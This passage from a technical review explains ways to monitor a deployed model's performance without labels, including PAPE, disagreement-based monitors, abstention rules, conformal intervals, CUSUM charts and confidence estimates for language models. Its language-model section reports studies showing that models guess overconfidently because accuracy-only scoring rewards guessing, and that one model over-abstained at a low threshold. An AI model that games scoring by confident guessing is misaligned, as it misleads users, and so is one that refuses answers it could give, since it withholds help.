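The two densities are hard to estimate separately, but the lender can get their ratio from a classifier that tells the two batches apart, like the one used to detect drift. If h(x) is that classifier's probability that a case with inputs x comes from production, and the batches contain n_ref and n_prod cases, then

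w(x) ≈ (n_ref / n_prod) × h(x) / (1 − h(x)).

In the freelancer example, suppose each batch has 2,000 applications, with 100 from freelancers in the reference data and 600 in production. Then h for a freelancer is 600/700, which gives a weight of 6. A salaried applicant's weight is 1,400/1,900, or about 0.74. If the model was wrong for 190 salaried applicants and 25 freelancers in the reference data, the weighted number of errors is 140 + 150 = 290, or 14.5% of 2,000. This is the correct error rate after the shift, and the lender can compute it without new labels.

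The estimate depends heavily on those 25 freelancers. By chance, the model might have been wrong for 20 or 30 freelancers instead, and the estimate would have been 13% or 16%. Large weights make the estimate noisy, and they occur where there are few reference data.

Białek and colleagues use the same weights differently in a method called probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE). They observe that covariate shift can make a model miscalibrated even though each type of applicant is as risky as before. Suppose that, among applicants to whom the loan model gives a 10% risk, salaried workers default 9% of the time and freelancers 29%. If 5% of this group are freelancers, the group's default rate is 10% and the model looks calibrated. If the share of freelancers rises to 30%, the default rate rises to 15%, but the model still gives these applicants a 10% risk.

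PAPE corrects for this in four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell reference inputs from production inputs.
2. Turn its probabilities into a weight for each reference case.
3. Fit a new calibration curve that converts the model's scores into default rates, using the reference outcomes and these weights. In the example, each freelancer counts six times and each salaried applicant 0.74 times, so the curve maps a score of 10% to 15%.
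4. Apply the curve to the scores of the production cases, and run CBPE on the results.

The new probabilities are for monitoring only, so the lender's decisions stay the same. PAPE also works with any model that produces scores, and the monitoring team does not have to retrain the model or inspect its internals.

Białek and colleagues prove that, for accuracy and other measures that are averages over single cases, PAPE's error is at most the average calibration error that remains on the production data. If the corrected probabilities are off by three points on average, the accuracy estimate is off by at most three points, apart from sampling noise. This bound explains why the method works, but it gives the lender no assurance about a particular month, because the remaining calibration error cannot be measured without labels.

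The alternative, multicalibration, prepares for the shift in advance by requiring the probabilities to be right within each of many groups as well as overall. A model whose probabilities are correct for freelancers and for salaried applicants separately stays calibrated however their proportions change. But the developer must identify the relevant groups beforehand and alter the model's scores to satisfy all of them, whereas PAPE only has to deal with the shift that has occurred.

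Białek and colleagues name two conditions under which PAPE may fail. One is concept shift. PAPE reuses the reference outcomes, so it assumes that the same application carries the same risk as before. The failed join described earlier also breaks this assumption, because it changes the risk that goes with a recorded income of zero. The other is production inputs with no counterpart in the reference data, such as business loans, because there is nothing to reweight. Even without these problems, the weights become harder to estimate as the number of columns grows.

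### A test on census data

The largest comparison of these methods uses public records from the US census. Białek and colleagues took five yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting income level or employment, in each of the 50 states. They trained five common types of model on data from 2015, used data from 2016 as the labelled reference, and treated data from 2017 and 2018 as production data. They dropped cases with too little reference data or with models that ranked worse than chance, which left 959 combinations of dataset and model. They then split the production data into 36,557 chunks of 2,000 rows and compared estimated with actual performance in each chunk.

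The scores below are average errors, measured in standard errors. One standard error is the amount by which performance would typically vary between random samples of 2,000 reference rows. F1 combines the two percentages from the CBPE example. "No change" assumes that the model performs as it did in 2016. Difference of confidence uses resampled reference data to estimate how much accuracy falls when average confidence falls by a given amount.

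| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Difference of confidence | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| No change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |

For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so PAPE reduces the average error from roughly 1.4 points under "no change" to 0.9. The difference is small, but little more improvement was possible because the real accuracy of a chunk varies by chance. Even if the model's performance were perfectly stable, "no change" would have an average error of about 0.8 standard errors, and PAPE comes fairly close to that. "No change" was accurate enough for changes within about two standard errors. PAPE's advantage was largest when performance had changed a lot, which is when a lender most needs the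 estimate.

PAPE's lead over plain importance weighting is narrower than one might expect from the theory. PAPE averages probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.7, while importance weighting averages outcomes that are either 0 or 1, so PAPE should be much less noisy if its calibration curve is exact. In practice, PAPE has to fit that curve to the same limited reference data. In a separate check on one Californian dataset, with chunks of 100 to 5,000 rows, every method got worse on small chunks, and importance weighting worsened the most.

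Three of PAPE's four developers and two of the four people behind the study of average confidence work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software, so they have a commercial interest in the result. However, Białek and colleagues published PAPE in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and others can repeat the test on the same public data. The more serious limitation is that the production data come from the same states as the reference data and from one to two years later, which makes the test easier than the problem facing a lender with two-year-old labels in a changing economy.

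In a second test, Białek and colleagues used eight datasets from TableShift, a collection built to contain larger shifts that need not be covariate shifts. PAPE again performed best, but its average error for accuracy was 1.52, against 2.11 for "no change", so it removed a smaller part of the avoidable error than in the first test. The reference data also included labelled cases from the shifted populations, which a real monitor would not have, so this result is probably optimistic.

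ATC scored poorly despite its results on images, partly because of noise. It estimates the error rate by counting cases in the chunk, and this count varies from chunk to chunk about as much as the real error rate does. Even without any shift, this noise could give ATC a score of up to about 1.1. Its scores for AUROC and F1 are less informative because its inventors meant it only for accuracy, and Białek and colleagues had to adapt it to the other two metrics.

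Confidence optimal transport (COT) is an even clearer example of how poorly success on one kind of data carries over to another. It measures how much probability one would have to move to turn the model's outputs into fully certain answers whose class frequencies match the reference data. Turning an output of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) into (1, 0, 0), for example, means moving 0.2. The average amount moved is the estimated error rate. The method assumes that the model is calibrated and that the class frequencies stay the same. On the damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, Lu and colleagues found an average error of 1.8 points for COT, compared with 4.6 for ATC. On the census data, COT scored 2.10 for accuracy, which is worse than assuming no change.

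One likely reason is that COT suits models that are nearly certain of most answers. If a weak loan model gives every applicant a 15.6% risk of default, and 15.6% do default, the model is calibrated. It is wrong 15.6% of the time because it predicts repayment for everyone. COT has to turn 15.6% of these outputs into certain defaults, a change of 0.844 each, and the rest into certain repayments, a change of 0.156 each. It therefore estimates an error rate of 26%, although nothing has shifted.

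### Disagreement between models

All the methods so far rely on the outputs of a single model, whose biases may grow when the data shift. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* and propose using a large, separately trained model as a second reference. An older approach compares the model with other models trained on the same data.

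Suppose the lender trains two copies of the loan model that differ only in their random starting point. Both copies learn the answer where the training data make it clear, but they often disagree where the data are thin or contradictory, because their answers there depend on the starting point. Since each copy answers yes or no, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree.

The rate of disagreement equals the error rate if, among similar applicants, the share who default matches the probability that a newly trained copy predicts default. Suppose both are q and the copies predict independently. Two copies then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). A single copy marks a repayer as a defaulter in q(1 − q) of cases and a defaulter as a repayer in another q(1 − q), so its error rate is also 2q(1 − q). With q = 0.2, both rates are 32%. When the condition holds, the lender can therefore estimate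 the error rate by counting disagreements, which requires no labels. Jiang and colleagues proposed this estimate in 2021.

The condition is that the copies, taken together, are calibrated on the production data. Garg and colleagues object that this seldom holds after a shift. The method also misses errors that the copies share. If a large employer closes and its workers begin to default, both copies will still approve them. In the image tests by Lu and colleagues, the disagreement estimate was off by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 34 on Tiny ImageNet, and was consistently too low. They suspect that the copies were too similar because both started from the same pretrained weights. This is a serious practical problem because developers very often start from pretrained weights.

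Agreement-on-the-line, which Baek and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs several models but not calibration. They found that when the accuracies of many networks on old and new data lie on a straight line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree tend to lie on the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's production accuracy from its reference accuracy. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of reference cases and 80% of production cases, and another on 94% and 86%. Each one-point drop in reference agreement then corresponds to a 1.5-point drop in production agreement, so a model with 92% accuracy on reference data should have about 83% in production. The actual method rescales the percentages before fitting the line. It assumes that accuracy follows a line and that agreement follows the same one.

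Other researchers look for an upper limit on the error. Let D_ref(f, g) be the share of reference cases on which the deployed model f and some other rule g give different answers, and D_prod(f, g) the same for production. If g is the true rule, these shares are simply the error rates, so

error_prod = error_ref + [D_prod(f, g) − D_ref(f, g)].

The true rule is unknown, but one can train a critic to agree with the model on the reference data and disagree with it as often as possible on the production data. If the true rule is the same for both batches and is among those the critic could have learned, then the model's error rate cannot rise by more than the largest increase in disagreement that any critic can achieve. Suppose the model's tested error is 10%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 2% of reference cases and 14% of production cases. The production error is then at most 22%.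 Rosenfeld and Garg developed bounds of this kind in 2023 under the name disagreement discrepancy. A low bound is useful, but a high one may only mean that the critic is very flexible.

### D3M

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* introduces a monitor called D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring), which also looks for the model's sharpest critic. Detectron, an earlier method, fine-tunes new models to disagree with the deployed one each time a batch arrives, and needs the original training data to do so. D3M instead draws the critics at random from a distribution that it learned during training. It works as follows:

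1. The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible logits for each input, in the form of a normal distribution, where an ordinary network would produce a single set. The model's official answer comes from averaging over this range.
2. From labelled or unlabelled reference inputs held back from training, the developer draws a small batch, say 20 cases. For each case the program draws many alternative sets of logits and picks an answer at random from the probabilities that each set implies. This gives many alternative lists of 20 answers. The program records the highest share of answers on which any list differs from the official one.
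3. Many repetitions of the second step show how high this maximum usually gets on familiar data. The threshold is its 90th percentile, if the developer accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%.
4. In use, the program makes the same calculation for each batch of 20 production inputs and raises an alarm if the maximum passes the threshold.

D3M produces an alarm but no estimated error rate, so it lacks the main attraction of the second view. It also requires a neural network with this special last layer, so a lender could not attach it to an existing model made of decision trees.

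The theory behind D3M assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same and that the model type is flexible enough to express the true rule. If the error then rises, the true rule is an alternative that disagrees more with the deployed model on the new data, so a harmful shift always makes more disagreement possible. The paper's proof of the converse, that extra disagreement implies extra error, requires the rate of disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). Here κ is a limit on how far the mix of inputs has moved, measured as the largest change in the share of any set of inputs, and ε is the error allowed to the alternatives on reference data. But the inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so their share can rise by at most κ, and no real shift can meet the requirement. Evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts therefore has to come from experiments.

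The main experiment uses three datasets in which the model is known to perform worse on the new data: heart-disease records from different hospitals; CIFAR-10.1, a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test images; and Camelyon17, images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals. The table gives the percentage of batches on which each monitor raised an alarm. The last column gives the best result among five tests for drift or unfamiliar inputs, including maximum mean discrepancy and a classifier that tells the batches apart.

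| Data | Inputs per batch | D3M | Detectron | Best drift test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38 | 24 | 15 |
| Heart disease | 20 | 25 | 57 | 51 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69 | 82 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40 | 37 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 45 | 54 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74 | 83 | 12 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 89 | 97 | 42 |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 93 | 100 | 62 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 99 | 96 | 89 |

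The disagreement methods do best on CIFAR-10.1, where the new pictures closely resemble the old ones. With 50 pictures, the drift tests raise alarms barely more often than the 10% expected by chance, while Detectron and D3M catch most of the batches. This is good evidence that disagreement can reveal problems that drift tests miss on small samples. Detectron beats D3M in six of the nine rows, so D3M's advantage is that it takes less computation and needs no training data after deployment.

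On the heart-disease records, D3M's results were erratic. Its detection rate fell from 38% to 25% when the batch grew from 10 to 20 patients. Across ten runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 28 percentage points at 20 patients and 33 points at 50. A hospital could therefore get a good monitor or a nearly useless one, depending on the random seed used in training. At 50 patients, the plain classifier test caught 98% of the batches. D3M's developers acknowledge the noise and say that the method needs careful tuning. The temperature setting controls how freely the alternative answers vary, and setting it too high can produce an alarm on every batch.

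Performance falls in all three of these collections, so they cannot show whether a monitor avoids false alarms when performance holds up. To test that, the developers used hospital records from before 2018 to train a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, then tested it on each later half-year. The patients changed over time but the model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the other monitors. The developers then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients of other ages. Performance fell clearly, and D3M raised the alarm, but so did all the other monitors.

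## The second view applied to single answers: confidence and abstention

The lender can use the estimated error rate for a batch of applications to decide whether to keep using the model, but not to tell which applications to doubt. For that, the lender can check the model's confidence in each answer and let the model decide only when that confidence is high enough. Researchers call this abstention, selective prediction or the reject option.

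### When a referral is cheaper than an answer

C. K. Chow set out the standard rule in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs the lender 10, sending the case to a loan officer costs 1, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the model has a chance e of being wrong, answering costs 10e on average, so the lender should refer the case when

10e > 1, or e > 10%.

In general, the threshold is the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that referral makes sense only if it costs less than an error. For a yes-or-no model, it must cost less than half as much as an error, because the chance of error is never above 50%. The calculation also assumes that the loan officer is always right. If the officer is wrong 5% of the time, the effective cost of a referral rises to 1.5 and the threshold rises to 15%.

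The two kinds of error often have different costs. Suppose approving a future defaulter costs a lender 10, refusing a good borrower costs 2, and referring an applicant costs 1. For an applicant with default risk p, approval costs 10p on average and refusal costs 2(1 − p), so the lender should approve below a risk of 10%, refuse above 50%, and refer everyone in between.

Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it only matters which side of the threshold a probability falls on, so with a threshold of 90% it makes no difference whether an answer has a 95% or a 99% chance of being right. But if the model gives 95% confidence to an answer with only an 85% chance of being right, the lender accepts an answer it should have referred, at an average cost of 1.5. According to *The Data Replication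 Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain large errors.

Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. In the earlier batch of 1,000 applications, the model gave 600 answers at 95% confidence, 300 at 80% and 100 at 60%. This example assumes that the model is calibrated.

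| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Errors | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 130 | 13% | 1,300 |
| 80% | 90% | 90 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 60% | 30 | 5% | 700 |
| Refer everything | 0% | 0 | – | 1,000 |

The risk-coverage curve plots the second column against the fourth. Chow's threshold of 90% gives the third row, which has the lowest cost.

If the confidences in that example split 400, 350 and 250 a few months later, the same threshold would refer 60% of applications instead of 40%, and the risk on the rest would stay at 5%. Abstention would protect the lender, and the rise in referrals would be a warning. This works only while the model stays calibrated. If the confidences keep their original split but answers with 95% confidence become right only 85% of the time, the risk triples to 15% while referrals stay at 40%.

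### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong. It replaces a single prediction with a set or an interval that should contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the common version, split conformal prediction. For a model of flight delays and a target of 90%, it works like this:

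1. Fit the model, and set aside 999 flights with known delays that played no part in the fitting.
2. For each of these flights, compute the size of the miss, |actual delay − predicted delay|.
3. Sort the misses and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 22 minutes.
4. For each new flight, report the predicted delay plus or minus 22 minutes. A prediction of 10 minutes becomes an interval from 12 minutes early to 32 minutes late.

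The guarantee requires the 999 old flights and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 flights is equally probable. The new flight's miss is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model produces wide intervals.

For the loan model, the miss can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. If the 900th smallest is 0.85, the set for a new applicant contains every outcome with a probability of at least 15%. An applicant with a 10% risk of default gets the set "repay", while one with a 30% risk gets "repay or default", which is a natural reason for a referral. The remaining answers can be right less than 90% of the time, because the 90% rate also counts sets with both outcomes, which can't be wrong. If 20% of applicants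 get such a set, all the errors fall on the other 80%, and their error rate is 12.5%.

The coverage guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose that 5% of applicants are freelancers, and that the sets contain the true outcome for 92% of salaried applicants and 52% of freelancers. Overall coverage is still 90%, but a freelancer who hears that the method is "90% reliable" learns almost nothing about their own case. If freelancers then become 30% of applicants, overall coverage falls to 80%, because the old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. The drop could not be detected from the sets alone. Gibbs and Candès mention a repair by Tibshirani and colleagues that reweights the old cases, much as importance weighting does, but requires accurate weights and an unchanged P(Y|X).

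Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every type of applicant. For predictions of a number, *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that finite intervals cannot achieve this without further assumptions. A weaker guarantee is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that 99.5% coverage overall is enough for this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of it. The intervals this requires are very wide.

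The 90% is also an average over the possible choices of the set-aside cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the exact distribution of the coverage when there are no ties. With 999 set-aside cases, the true coverage is between about 88% and 92% for 95% of the possible choices. With only 99, it is between about 83% and 95%.

Gibbs and Candès deal with shift by adjusting the intervals after each outcome. In their adaptive conformal inference, the program uses a working miss rate α_t in place of the target α and updates it by

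α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next interval. A success raises it to 10.05%, so nine successes undo one miss.

They prove, without any assumption about the data, that the long-run share of misses approaches the target. With these settings, the share after T cases is within 181/T of 10%. That bound is too loose to rule anything out after 150 cases, but it narrows to 1.8 percentage points after 10,000. The guarantee can also be met by a run of narrow intervals that miss, followed by a run of infinitely wide ones, which always contain the true value.

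In a test on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, the adaptive method kept its coverage near 90% over two-year windows. Gibbs and Candès chose four stocks to plot because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. One plot shows the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis.

Stocks suit this method because the true outcome arrives the next day. A lender that learns outcomes after two years would be widening its intervals in response to two-year-old loans. The method belongs with the view that relies on real outcomes. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) aims to speed up the response, but the update rules it lists also require each true outcome.

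### Calibration on shifted data

Both Chow's rule and the calibrated estimates of the previous section depend on how accurate confidence remains when the data change. Ovadia and colleagues drew attention to this problem in a 2019 comparison, but most work on new calibration methods still tested them on data from the same source as the training data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) make this complaint in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, a much larger comparison. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners in mammography, new staining methods in tissue samples, and animal photographs from new places.

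Temperature scaling, the simplest correction they tested, changes a model's confidence without changing its answers. It divides all the logits by one number T before turning them into probabilities. Logits of 4 and 0 give a confidence of 98%, which drops to 88% with T = 2. The developer picks the T that best fits a set of labelled cases.

Fitting T on familiar pictures plus about 10% unrelated pictures of textures made single models better calibrated on the shifted data in all eight tasks. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifts. Presumably the textures help because no confident answer about them is justified, so they push T up and lower the confidence of every answer. That would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse.

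Roschewitz and colleagues found larger gains from the choice of model. Models that started from large pretrained networks were substantially better calibrated after a shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction was applied. Averaging three models also helped, and worked best when each model received ordinary temperature scaling before averaging. Adding the textures to these ensembles often did harm.

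These results can guide a developer's choices, but they don't show whether predictions made with 90% confidence will be correct 90% of the time on a hospital's new scanner. The researchers ranked the methods by their averages over known shifts, and they had labels for the shifted data. All the tasks also used images. The LendingClub models described earlier had lost calibration because the default rate had changed, and pictures of textures would not have helped correct that.

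### Language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. People increasingly use these models as predictors by asking them factual questions. There are four common ways to estimate a model's confidence in an answer.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence in an answer. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. However, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" all give the same answer. If the model splits its probability evenly among them, each wording gets only a third, even though the total probability of Paris is 1.

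Another way to measure confidence is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of the token for "true". Kadavath and colleagues introduced this measure, P(True), in 2022. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cautions that P(True) is not a probability of being correct until someone has recalibrated it on labelled answers.

Users can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden, but the percentage is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that training on text teaches a model how people express confidence but not how often they are right. Across the four models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the average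 gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 16 to 27 percentage points. The gap was 3 to 11 points for confidence based on token probabilities, though that measure had the advantage of a separate calibration step.

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answer varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

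1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge.
3. Take the share pᵢ of answers in each group and compute the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

This is Farquhar and colleagues' simpler version, which doesn't need token probabilities and performed about as well as the full one. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. A split of nine to one gives 0.33, and a split of four, three and three gives 1.09. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

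The tests covered 30 combinations of models and question sets, using open models from 2023. The method's AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy computed on exact wordings. A detector trained on the model's internal numbers also reached 0.69 and got worse on kinds of questions it had not been trained on. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one case it separated answers that gave only a year from answers that gave the full date, which made the measured uncertainty too high.

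Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, it may repeat the myth in all ten samples, and the entropy is then 0, the same as for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, as evidence that models reproduce familiar human errors. More samples don't help because they all come from the same model, just as a second copy of the loan model doesn't help when both copies approve the workers of a closed factory.

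### How well current models state their confidence

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them give a percentage with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

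The measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
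| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always do better than older ones. Flash-Lite, for example, did not, though it was among Google's latest.

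The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a good score may just mean that a model is usually right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, and since lower is better, this shows that it was more confident on the questions it got right, as abstention requires. This is good evidence that stated confidence carries information, at least for the best models. However, the test is small, includes only one human for comparison, and uses questions unlike those in most everyday use. ffrench-Constant and colleagues add that the stated percentages may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

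### Why models guess

A model may have usable confidence estimates and still answer when it should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so a model scores highest if it always guesses. Developers choose data and methods that raise these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

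The same researchers, three of whom were then at OpenAI, expanded the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Of ten influential tests they examined, only one gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
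| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy o4-mini wins, despite making nearly four times as many errors.

They propose subtracting a penalty L for each error and stating the penalty in the question. An answer with a chance p of being right is then worth p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). This is Chow's rule again. For the lender with costs of 10 and 1, a correct answer is 1 better than a referral and an error is 9 worse, so L is 9 and the threshold is 90%.

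In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models. They also tested a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The table shows accuracy when the question included nothing about scoring, and the score when it included a rule equivalent to L = 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score | Score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
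| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its score under the penalty. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

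This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise caution. It doesn't prove that such scores made the models guess, because nobody here trained the same model under two scoring schemes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing that scoring affects guessing. It reports that training with a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

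A model may abstain more often because of how a prompt is worded, without following the confidence threshold the prompt sets. Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when a higher threshold should have raised it.

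Moon then gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. These models are small, and the four larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the stakes. But size doesn't entirely remove the problem. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o, given a threshold of only 10%, abstained on 47% of questions.

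The obvious alternative is to have a separate program decide whether to answer by comparing the model's confidence with the threshold. Moon did this with recalibrated P(True). The program can't answer more questions when the threshold rises, and at a threshold of 50% it clearly beat the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" instruction. In that test, Moon calibrated with labels from the same questions. When Moon calibrated on one collection of trivia questions and applied the result to another, the program did worse than the models' own decisions at a threshold of 75%. An operator would need labelled answers to the new questions to notice that the program was doing worse.

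## Third view: measure errors against real outcomes

In the third view, a safeguard should compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. Counting the cases where they differ will reveal a rise in the error rate whatever its cause. The count goes up if hard-to-predict freelancers start applying, if more borrowers default everywhere, if a factory closes and its workers stop paying, or if a failed join attaches the wrong incomes. The estimates in the second view are reliable only if the model stays calibrated or the risk of each type of applicant stays the same, and the lender can't check either condition without labels. Supporters of the third view would therefore spend the monitoring budget on getting more labels and getting them sooner.

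Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, add that a monitor should warn only of harmful shifts, and that the usual types of shift are a poor guide to when it should warn. An epidemic makes a disease more common, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the result. A shift can also be harmless. In one of their examples, the share of positive cases falls from 70% to 30%, but the classifier keeps working because the two classes barely overlap.

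### Control charts and CUSUM

Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. It plots a measurement over time, with a centre line and limits that are usually three standard deviations away. Suppose the lender's model had an error rate of 10% in testing, and 100 loans reach a final outcome each week. The weekly error rate then has a standard deviation of 3 points, so the upper limit is 19%. A jump to 40% would show up at once. But if the error rate rises to 15%, the weekly figure exceeds 19% only about 11% of the time, and the chart takes nine weeks on average to raise an alarm. It is this slow because each point uses only one week's data.

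The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the evidence up. Hospitals use it to monitor the results of treatment, and *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the version for outcomes that are either good or bad:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + W_t)

W_t = ln(c_A / c₀) after an error, and W_t = ln((1 − c_A) / (1 − c₀)) after a correct answer.

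Here c₀ is the normal error rate and c_A is the smallest unacceptable one. For rates of 10% and 20%, an error adds 0.69 and a correct answer subtracts 0.12. Ten loans might go like this, with an alarm at 2:

| Loan | Model's answer | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.69 |
| 4 | right | 0.58 |
| 5 | right | 0.46 |
| 6 | wrong | 1.15 |
| 7 | right | 1.03 |
| 8 | wrong | 1.73 |
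| 9 | wrong | 2.42 (alarm) |
| 10 | right | 2.30 |

The sum never drops below zero. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, explains that this keeps a good run from hiding a later decline. Without the floor, 50 correct answers in a row would take the sum down to −5.9, and it would take nine errors to bring it back above zero.

A limit of 2 is too low for most purposes. With these weights, the chart would on average raise a false alarm about every 180 loans and detect a doubling of the error rate after about 32 loans. Raising the limit to 4 increases the average gap between false alarms to roughly 1,900 loans, but detection then takes about 75. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes choosing the limit as balancing these two averages.

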